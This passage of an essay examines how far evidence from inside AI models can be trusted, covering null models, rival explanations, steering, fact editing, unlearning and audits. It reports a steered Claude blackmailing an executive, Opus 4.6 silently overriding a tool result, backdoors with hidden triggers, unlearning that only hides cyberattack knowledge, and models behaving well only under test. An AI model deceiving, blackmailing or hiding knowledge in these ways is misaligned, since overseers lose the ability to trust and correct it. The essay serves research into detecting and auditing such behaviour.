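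The dead salmon study showed why researchers need to correct for multiple comparisons, and its corrected analysis gave the right answer, but people often cite it for other reasons. According to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, some bloggers reported that the fish was still thinking, or that it was evidence of a soul. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) complain that people, mostly outside the field, still cite the study as proof that brain scanning is unreliable. They blame its only picture, which shows the coloured voxels before the correction but not the blank result afterwards. They also scanned another dead fish and got the same results before and after correction.

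Only part of the field had been making this mistake. Bennett told Live Science that he wanted to persuade "the minority of researchers who report uncorrected statistics". In their full 2010 paper, Bennett and colleagues counted how many brain-imaging studies from 2008 had corrected their statistics. The share ranged from 60 to 75% across five journals, but was only 9 out of 42 at one conference poster session.

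Interpretability researchers also use the dead salmon as an example, with some of the same inaccuracies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) opens with the claim that standard analyses of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted social emotions. But most papers in those five journals already corrected for multiple comparisons, and the salmon test compared photographs with rest, not one emotion with another.

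The original lesson still applies to AI models. A researcher who tests a million sparse-autoencoder features for a match with a concept, at a significance threshold of 0.001, should expect about 1,000 matches by chance.

### Random networks as a control

The salmon worked as a test because everyone knew it was not thinking about the photographs. A *null model* is a system that lacks the property a method is meant to detect, so the method should find nothing in it. For a neural network, the obvious choice is a copy with random weights, which has learned nothing.

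*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports such a test on BERT, an older language model from Google. The team gave it random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked in its activations for signs of whether each review was positive. Some patterns correlated with the answer at *p* < 0.05, and a probe predicted the answer better than chance. The team expects the correlations, like the salmon's voxels, to disappear after a correction for multiple tests.

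A correction does not deal with the probe. Random weights scramble what a network does with words, but each word still produces its own characteristic numbers. A probe can learn that the numbers for "awful" go with bad reviews, even though the network has no idea what "awful" means. Beating random guessing is therefore too easy a test, and the team proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones. If the method does at least as well on *k* out of *B* random networks as on the trained one, the *p*-value is

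*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so the test need not take much compute. The team used 100 random networks and tried three kinds of probe.

| What the probe tried to read | Model | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review was positive | BERT | No layer was significantly better |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers were significantly better |
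| The latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | The final layers were clearly better |

The review probe had beaten guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model. Its failure against random networks means that this accuracy is no evidence that training created a representation of sentiment, since much of the same information was available from the words alone. The failure doesn't prove that BERT has no such representation.

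The geography label survived a test in which the team randomised the layers but kept the trained numbers for each word. Those numbers alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers did better. So the model did more with location than store it with the word, but most of what an ordinary probe would have detected as the model's "map" was there before the first layer.

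Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Researchers often judge their features by having a language model describe each one and scoring how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that these scores can be as good for an untrained network as for a trained one.

A pattern that passes a comparison with a null model still needs further tests. The hypothetical desperation pattern could be absent from random networks and still be active in 20% of the cases where it shouldn't be.

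### Explanations that fit equally well

A finding can also be real and repeatable without showing which explanation is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deeper problem and illustrates it with a tiny system. An input *X* is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output *Y* is 1 if either *A* or *B* is 1.

One researcher switches *B* off, sees that the output still follows the input, and concludes that *A* is the mechanism. Another switches *A* off, sees the same result, and concludes that the mechanism is *B*. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because the two are equally simple. Statisticians call this *non-identifiability*, meaning that several incompatible accounts fit the data equally well. An *identification assumption* is a condition that must hold for the data to single out one causal account. Here, both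 researchers wrongly assumed that the system has no backup path.

A better experiment resolves the dispute by setting *A* and *B* to 1, one at a time, while the input is 0. Setting *A* to 1 makes the output 1, which could not happen if only *B* mattered. Setting *B* to 1 likewise rules out the account in which only *A* matters. The right experiment is obvious in this system but hard to find in a large network, where backup paths may come into use only in some contexts.

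*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how many rival explanations a real network allows, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 parts of this network that could each compute XOR alone. They then counted the ways to interpret each part as a sequence of logical steps, such as AND and OR, that matched its neurons' activity. Each part had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

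They also worked in the other direction, starting from two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that, when altered, behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total. A team that had considered only one algorithm would have found excellent causal evidence for it.

The problem was worse in larger networks, with the median number of interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logical tasks reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

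Having many explanations is not always a problem. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities and predict the same results. If someone only wants to predict a model's answers, any explanation that predicts them will do. But explanations that fit the data so far may give different predictions in a new situation, and people adopt a practice because they expect it to work in new situations. A developer who believed only *A* mattered might remove *A* to stop a behaviour, but *B* would still produce it.

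Careful researchers have reached rival explanations of similar networks. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues studied small networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. They concluded that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and, in effect, multiply the matrices. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied similar networks on the same task and concluded that they sort rearrangements into families, called cosets, and use those to work out the answer. Both papers passed peer review at the same leading conference. Later that year, Wilson Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed and used it to bring the two accounts closer together. Conditions for interpreting these networks were unusually good because the task was pure mathematics with a known right answer, whereas nobody has a comparable definition of a concept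 like desperation.

### Attention heads that fail to carry an operation

The difficulty also applies to attention heads, which move information between tokens in a language model. Researchers commonly assign a head a role, such as "selects addition", if it passes three checks: removing it damages the behaviour, a probe can read the relevant information from it, and restoring its activation repairs the damage.

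In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) added a fourth check. If a head carries the instruction to add, copying its activation into a prompt that asks for subtraction should make the model add. Quirke ran this check on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

In one case, a version of Alibaba's Qwen model had to add and subtract clock times. Removing five selected heads cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 6.5 on average. Restoring the most important of the five while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by a factor of about 3.4, which looks like a success.

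In the control, copying from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target still raised the corresponding answer by a factor of about 3.8, so the head was evidently carrying something general about its original prompt, not the instruction to add. Quirke's main comparison lists eight heads or groups of heads that had passed the first three checks, and all eight failed the fourth.

The copying method may be too weak to detect an instruction that is present. Quirke checked this with a vector already known to carry a task. Adding the vector raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task unclear, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Quirke had tested the heads on the second, harder kind of prompt, so their failure does not prove that the model lacks a portable "add" instruction. Quirke also completed the full test for only about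 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Still, the heads' failure shows that the three usual checks are not enough to establish that a head carries an operation from one prompt to another.

### One direction, four behaviours

Directions have a similar problem. Many researchers rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. On this view, moving further along a direction means more of the same concept, so doubling the "angry" vector should produce a stronger representation of anger.

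Hewitt (2026) built a counterexample in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He trained a single vector that, when added at four different strengths, steers a language model towards four different tasks, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. Someone who tested the vector at only one strength would give it a sensible name, but would have named it differently after testing it at another. He also made two vectors that each steered towards their own task, but whose sum steered towards a third, unrelated task.

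One objection is that Hewitt designed the vector to behave this way, while most researchers get theirs by averaging activations over contrasting texts, which might produce more natural vectors. He replies that averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that trained vectors often steer better. He invites anyone who thinks naturalness matters to define it so that it excludes his examples. The challenge is fair, but his experiment shows only that such directions exist and doesn't show that researchers often find them by accident. He accepts that some directions may well be linear.

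The emotion vectors are a milder example that nobody designed. Adding a little of the "angry" vector made Claude blackmail the executive more often, while adding more made it expose the affair to the whole company. The label still fits, since both responses are recognisably angry, but the behaviour a developer would care about changed with the amount added. Hewitt advises expecting a network to respond to any intervention in complicated ways and putting the effort into evaluating the results.

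### What makes a label credible

Some labels may still be useful. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, a brain-imaging study from 2023, describes how researchers treated activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of mental conflict for years, until others showed that effort alone can produce the same activity. Some scientists then decided that all reverse inferences were invalid, which the study calls too pessimistic. The right evidence can make a weak inference strong.

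Poldrack recommended looking for behaviour that supports the conclusion drawn from brain activity. One team had inferred from brain scans that certain moral dilemmas engage people's emotions. It also found that people took longer to approve of actions such as pushing someone off a bridge than to reject them, as they might if they had to overcome an emotional reaction. The response times added real support for the team's inference because they did not depend on any assumption about brain areas.

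When several methods agree, the probability that desperation drives the behaviour can rise quickly. In the desperation example, the pattern is four times as likely to be active when desperation drives the behaviour as when it does not. A second sign with the same ratio would raise the probability from 31% to 64%, and a third would raise it to 88%. These figures assume that the signs' errors are independent. A probe and a sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations may both respond to a desperate user, in which case the second adds little evidence.

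Causal tests help most when they could have shown that the label was wrong, as the Tylenol test of the "afraid" vector could have. Reading the "desperate" vector just before the reply should also help by excluding some false alarms caused by desperate users, since the emotion vectors barely carried over from the user's message to the start of the reply. It would not exclude false alarms that occur while the model is writing about a desperate character.

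Recent work on neurons is another reason for optimism. Researchers had widely believed that a single neuron mixes several unrelated concepts, and they built sparse autoencoders largely for that reason. That belief was already weakening when *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with the features in a model's own layers. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

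If this holds for other models, researchers will have less of the freedom that makes labels unreliable. A sparse autoencoder's features depend on how researchers train it, but a model's neurons are the same for everyone who studies it, so two teams that disagree about a neuron are at least discussing the same object.

But a neuron that rarely contributes two concepts at once may still contribute different concepts at different times, and a neuron with one main use may have minor ones. The false-alarm rate measures those other uses. Even a neuron that responds only to desperation could respond to anyone's desperation, so a monitor that relied on it would still need a way to identify whose desperation it had detected.

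## Finding where something is represented versus being able to change it

Suppose a direction in a model's activations does represent desperation. A developer who wants a calmer model still has to find out whether changing that direction will produce one. People often confuse three claims here. The first is that a researcher can read a property from the activations. The second is that the representation affects what the model does. The third and most demanding is that acting on the representation reliably produces the intended change on new inputs without much damage to anything else.

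### What each kind of evidence supports

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about the insides of AI models using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs. Evidence from one rung cannot by itself establish a claim on a higher one. Their main example is a chat model that refuses harmful requests unless someone gets round its training with a specially written prompt, called a jailbreak.

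| Rung | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations in this layer predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer plays any part in refusing |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal on the prompts tested | Whether this is the model's only mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks |
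| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | That change would have worked in that run | Whether it would work on any other prompt |

If *y* stands for refusal and *h* for the activations, association means that P(*y* | *h*) differs from P(*y*). To measure the effect of an intervention, researchers compare P(*y*) with P(*y* | do(*h* = *h*′)), where "do" means that they set the activations to *h*′ rather than observe them at that value. Activations can predict refusal without affecting it. For example, an early layer might detect that a request concerns weapons, and this detection might both cause the refusal and leave a trace in a later layer. A probe on the later layer would then predict refusal very well, but changing the trace would have no effect on refusal.

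The causal ladder has no separate rung for dependable control, which is a claim about how interventions will work on inputs nobody has tried yet. A successful steering experiment therefore supports that claim only as far as the new inputs resemble the ones tested. A counterfactual result can't establish it either, because it concerns a single run. Joshi and colleagues refer to the theory of *transportability*, which sets out when a causal effect measured in one setting will hold in another.

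They also examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take roughly half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which can imply causation but which some researchers use out of habit.

### Editing a fact where the model stores it

A probe can find where a property is represented even if the model does not use that property, so editing it there may not change the model's behavior. Such a failure is harder to explain in research on editing facts, where the evidence about location was causal.

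In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that rewrites a fact in a language model by changing the weights in one layer. They chose the layer using *causal tracing*, a technique for locating the activations that carry the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the seemingly obvious assumption that one should edit a fact where the model stores it.

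Causal tracing compares three runs of a model. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers then add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

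*e* = [*p*(restored) − *p*(noisy)] / [*p*(normal) − *p*(noisy)]

For example, if restoring some layers brought "Seattle" back to 0.462, those layers would have a tracing effect of 0.5. Meng and colleagues found that early layers had the largest effects on average across facts. ROME therefore edits layer 6 by default in GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters.

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J already knew and traced where each one appeared to be stored. Many appeared to lie outside the layers that ROME and similar methods edit. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a falsehood, such as the Autonomous University of Madrid being in Sweden, and repeated this at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

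The location that tracing found for a fact was a poor guide to where an edit would work best. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME worked so well at almost every layer that tracing had little left to explain. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, so tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

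Tracing helped most with an artificial kind of edit that the team had designed to resemble tracing, in which the model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject. Even for these edits, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. The results were similar with a second model, a second set of facts and another way of locating them.

The mistake here was to treat evidence about one intervention as evidence about another. Causal tracing provides causal evidence, not just correlations, because it intervenes on the model. But it shows the effect of restoring an activation, while an editor needs to know the effect of changing a weight. Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens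 that some do." They offer this as a hypothesis and do not test it.

Like batch normalisation, ROME worked even though one of the reasons for its design did not hold up. Tracing was still somewhat useful because it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better on average when it acts there. The study covered only short English statements and fairly small models.

Raising the probability of one answer to one prompt is still far from dependable control. Joshi and colleagues cite later research in which edited models went back to the old fact when someone paraphrased the question, and separate edits did not combine.

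More recent work looked for facts in individual neurons instead of whole layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, even though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A Chinese news report on their research, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the number as between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. When the researchers intervened on the neurons that help recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The intervention changed the answer but did not make the model admit ignorance.

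### Steering against prompting

A developer can usually change a model's behaviour by asking it to behave differently or training it further, so methods that change its internals have to be compared with both. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 500 concepts in two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

They tested reading and control separately. For reading, each method had to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that did not. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For control, the model had to follow ordinary instructions while working in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept (*c*), its relevance to the instruction (*i*) and its fluency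 (*f*). The team combined the ratings as a harmonic mean:

*S* = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a model cannot do well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignoring the question.

| Method | Reading (AUROC) | Control (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which trains a small change to the activations | not tested | 0.741 |
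| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both reading and control | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for controlling them. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a better sparse autoencoder feature for each concept, the method's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but its control score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

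A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, which makes the high reading scores less impressive. The control scores may also be unfair to sparse autoencoders, because their features came with automatically written labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. But prompting's lead over the vector methods was wider on the larger model. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score of ReFT-r1, the best vector method, fell slightly.

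Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to give sparse autoencoders a fairer test. They labelled features using the tags, such as "baseball", that people put on Stack Exchange posts, and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. In several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting.

They reused the original LoRA score, which was measured on the original concepts. They reran prompting on the new labels, and its score improved too, perhaps because the labels were simpler, so LoRA might also have improved. They also kept only the features that best matched a tag, so their result shows that some features steer well, but a developer may still find none for the concept that matters. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as a "controlled" form of damage to the model. They think it is more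 useful in research than in products, because researchers can use it to check whether a feature's label is right.

One objection is that prompting has an unfair advantage because models are trained to follow prompts. This matters much less to someone choosing a method than to a scientist comparing theories of what happens inside a model. Prompting also does not always win, as the earlier comparison on personality traits showed.

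Safety researchers would most like internal control when a prompt cannot help, as with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when it meets a particular trigger. Anthropic had reported that simple probes could detect models with backdoors. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a probe direction from the questions Anthropic had used and tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with it. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who suspects a backdoor does not normally know the trigger. The team also warns that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a developer could easily overestimate the method's safety.

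### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Sparse autoencoders might still be worth using if they were good at detecting concepts. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They were interested in prompts unlike those in the training data, because a filter that recognises only familiar attacks is of little use. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also needed little compute. After this and parallel work, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

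Another group reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Sparse autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary classifiers brought no consistent gain. The group had hoped they would help, and in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* its members recall being "initially tricked by promising results" several times, until they found a strong baseline and the improvement disappeared. An internal method can look useful for a long time if nobody compares it with a strong, simpler method.

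One possible reason for the poor results is that sparse autoencoders miss most of the features present. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. This is compatible with Jørgensen and Hansen's more favourable result, since a method can find a few features that steer well and still miss most of the others.

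### Unlearning that hides knowledge

*Unlearning* is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Developers often check whether it worked by asking the model questions on the subject. If the model scores no better than guessing, the knowledge appears to be gone.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested publicly available models that had undergone unlearning to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the unlearning methods tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to 新智元, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

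In the probe experiments, researchers could read a concept but could not control the behaviour. Here, developers changed how the model behaved on a test and wrongly inferred that they had changed what it knew. The difference between hiding knowledge and removing it matters most when a company publishes a model's weights, because other people can then alter the model. If people can reach a chatbot only through a company's website, hiding the knowledge may still give some protection, especially alongside other safeguards.

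Researchers can also discover the problem without examining a model's insides. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a separate controlled study in which changing the questions and prompts revealed a similar gap. Standard tests had suggested that the models had forgotten the information, but it could still be recovered. Both studies added a stricter test of the claimed benefit.

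The same standard should apply to unlearning methods that start from an internal finding. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, used sparse autoencoder features to reduce a model's ability to answer harmful questions while preserving its performance on harmless ones. That is an advance if the aim is to block answers. To show that the knowledge is gone, they would also need evidence that nobody can easily recover it.

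### Internal findings that led to better methods

Internal methods have done best in auditing, where the aim is to discover what a model has learned to do. Shone and Dunlap gave 68 models that they or others had trained further to an AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5. Fifty-eight of the models had a hidden behaviour, such as repeating a false fact someone had taught them. The auditor did not know what training each model had received.

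新智元 reports the results of 174 audits with each set of tools. When the auditor could see only a model's outputs, it identified the hidden behaviour 40% of the time. When it could also steer the model along the direction that the extra training had changed most, it succeeded 61% of the time. Adding readings from individual neurons raised this to 75%. One model would talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027, and none of the test prompts mentioned that year, so its outputs contained no evidence of the behaviour.

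The same model, Claude Opus 5.5, also judged whether each audit was right, using descriptions of the training. Auditors of a new model would have no such descriptions. The comparison still properly tests how the tools affect audit outcomes, because the auditor had the same job each time and the researchers knew the right answers.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar success with a different tool. The tool consists of one copy of a model trained to describe an activation in words and another trained to reconstruct the activation from the description. AI agents with this tool outperformed the baselines on a benchmark that required auditors to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misbehave.

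Reading was enough for these tasks because the auditor only had to learn something, not change the model. Prompting was also a weaker alternative than in *AxBench*, because an auditor who does not know what a model is hiding does not know what to ask, whereas a developer who wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge can ask for it. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved its research in this direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now puts less emphasis on fully decomposing models and more on present-day safety work, such as detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of bad behaviour.

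Internal methods also have an advantage when labelled examples are scarce. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, individual neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* mentions an earlier experiment with little labelled data, in which switching off sparse autoencoder features worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text. The paper cautions that this and other promising results each come from a single example, and that their baselines varied in strength.

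Methods that researchers built for control did better at it than methods that relied on what a probe found. ReFT-r1, which was trained to steer as well as read, scored more than five times as high as the linear probe on control. Shone and Dunlap also found that the vectors individual neurons add to a model's activations could steer behaviour about as well as trained methods. They had chosen those neurons partly by what each one contributes to the output, which is more closely related to control than what makes the neuron active.

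Developers can also decide in advance where a model will store something. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes work by the company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic, on knowledge that people can use for good or harm. According to a summary, *Anthropic develops GRAM removable dual use knowledge modules* (2026), the method places four categories of such knowledge in separate modules during training. Developers can then delete any combination of modules, so a single training run gives 16 (2⁴) versions of the model.

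Deleting a module removed the capability as effectively as leaving the relevant material out of the training data, without making the model worse in general. The team tested models with up to 5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. The deleted knowledge was at least as hard to recover as after ordinary unlearning, but that shows little if most unlearning only hides knowledge. The comparison with leaving material out is more impressive, because a model that never saw the material has no knowledge of it to recover.

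## Internal evidence in decisions to release or rely on a system

After an auditor finds a hidden behaviour in a model, somebody still has to decide whether to use the model. Evidence from inside the model can raise a doubt for that person to investigate or give them a reason to stop investigating. In medicine, people offered such evidence as reassurance years before AI companies began to audit chatbots.

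### Heatmaps in medical imaging

A doctor can't tell how a classifier that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia reached the probability it gives. Developers therefore often added a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the X-ray and meant to highlight the areas that most influenced the prediction. If the highlighted areas cover the patch of lung that worries the doctor, the prediction seems more trustworthy. Trusting it for this reason assumes that the map shows what the classifier used, and that a classifier using the right area is more likely to be correct.

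In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested the first assumption on ordinary photographs and simple images such as handwritten digits. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained classifiers on shuffled labels. A heatmap that shows what a model has learned should change greatly in both tests. Plain gradients and the popular method Grad-CAM passed. Maps from guided backpropagation, another common method, hardly changed when the later layers were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any trained model. A doctor might find such a map convincing just because it follows the outlines of the organs.

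Passing those tests is only a minimum requirement. In 2022 Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on chest X-rays showing ten conditions. They measured how much each heatmap overlapped the areas radiologists had outlined, and whether its hottest point fell inside them. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes. A poor match could mean that the heatmap doesn't accurately show what the classifier used, or that the classifier used the wrong part of the image. Neither researchers making this comparison nor doctors looking at a heatmap can tell which is the case.

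Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that even an accurate heatmap would not justify trust in an individual diagnosis. A bright patch over the lung might reflect a sign of pneumonia or an irrelevant detail in the same place, and doctors tend to assume that the classifier used what they would have looked for. The researchers recommended rigorous validation, on patients at the same hospital and elsewhere, as a more direct way to show that a system works. They still thought explanations could help people develop and audit systems.

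An earlier study shows how the two kinds of evidence can work together. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier on X-rays from two hospital systems. It scored 0.93 on new images from those systems but only 0.82 on images from a third (guessing would score 0.5). The test on the third system showed how much performance fell, and heatmaps suggested why. They highlighted the markers that technicians place at the edge of an X-ray, which differ between hospitals. About 34% of the images from one of the original systems showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so the classifier could make better predictions by recognising where an image came from.

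Recent guidance gives explanations a smaller role. FUTURE-AI, guidelines published in 2025 by 117 experts from 50 countries, recommends that developers establish with users whether explanations are needed, and then evaluate them with those users. It also recommends validation on outside data. AI-supported breast cancer screening now has much stronger evidence than a heatmap could provide. In a Swedish trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to screening with or without AI support. They reported in 2025 that AI support found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' readings by 44%. In 2026 they reported that cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76 without it. A hospital can rely on those figures without knowing what the system looked at, as long as its patients and equipment are similar enough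 to those in the trial.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Companies that release chatbots have no equivalent of that trial for rare and catastrophic behaviour. They can't measure how often it happens by waiting for disasters, and a model might behave well only while it is being tested, so internal evidence becomes more attractive. Anthropic's audits now include the natural language autoencoder, which uses one copy of a model to describe activations and another to reconstruct them. Its descriptions are far easier to read than a heatmap.

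The first copy, the *verbaliser*, receives a prompt asking it to explain a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token. It writes a few short paragraphs. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, sees only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to reduce the error

*L* = average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²

where *h* is the activation and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. They report success as the fraction of variance explained,

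1 − *L* / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The finished tools reach 0.6 to 0.8, so the text leaves out a fair amount.

This error does not measure whether a description is true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle invent a private code. The researchers looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. The descriptions are readable largely because the verbaliser first learns to imitate guesses by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and writes what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Further training makes the descriptions more informative, but the researchers acknowledge that starting from these guesses introduces unknown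 biases.

Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The paper is more careful, warning that the verbaliser could make its own inferences and describe things that are not in the activation.

### What the tool added to the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the auditors changed the drink to champagne. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions named the right language well before the model used it and rarely named any other foreign language.

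The auditors suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is good support for their suspicion because the data exist independently of the tool. Training a version of the model without those examples would have tested more directly whether they caused the problem.

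The audit also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results its tools returned. In one test, the model had to solve a sum with a code tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out in advance. To check, the team used *attribution graphs*, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it outweighed the feature for the tool's result.

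The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team took this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. This part of the explanation matters most for a decision about release, but it has less support than the part about the arithmetic, because the attribution graph does not show the model's intent.

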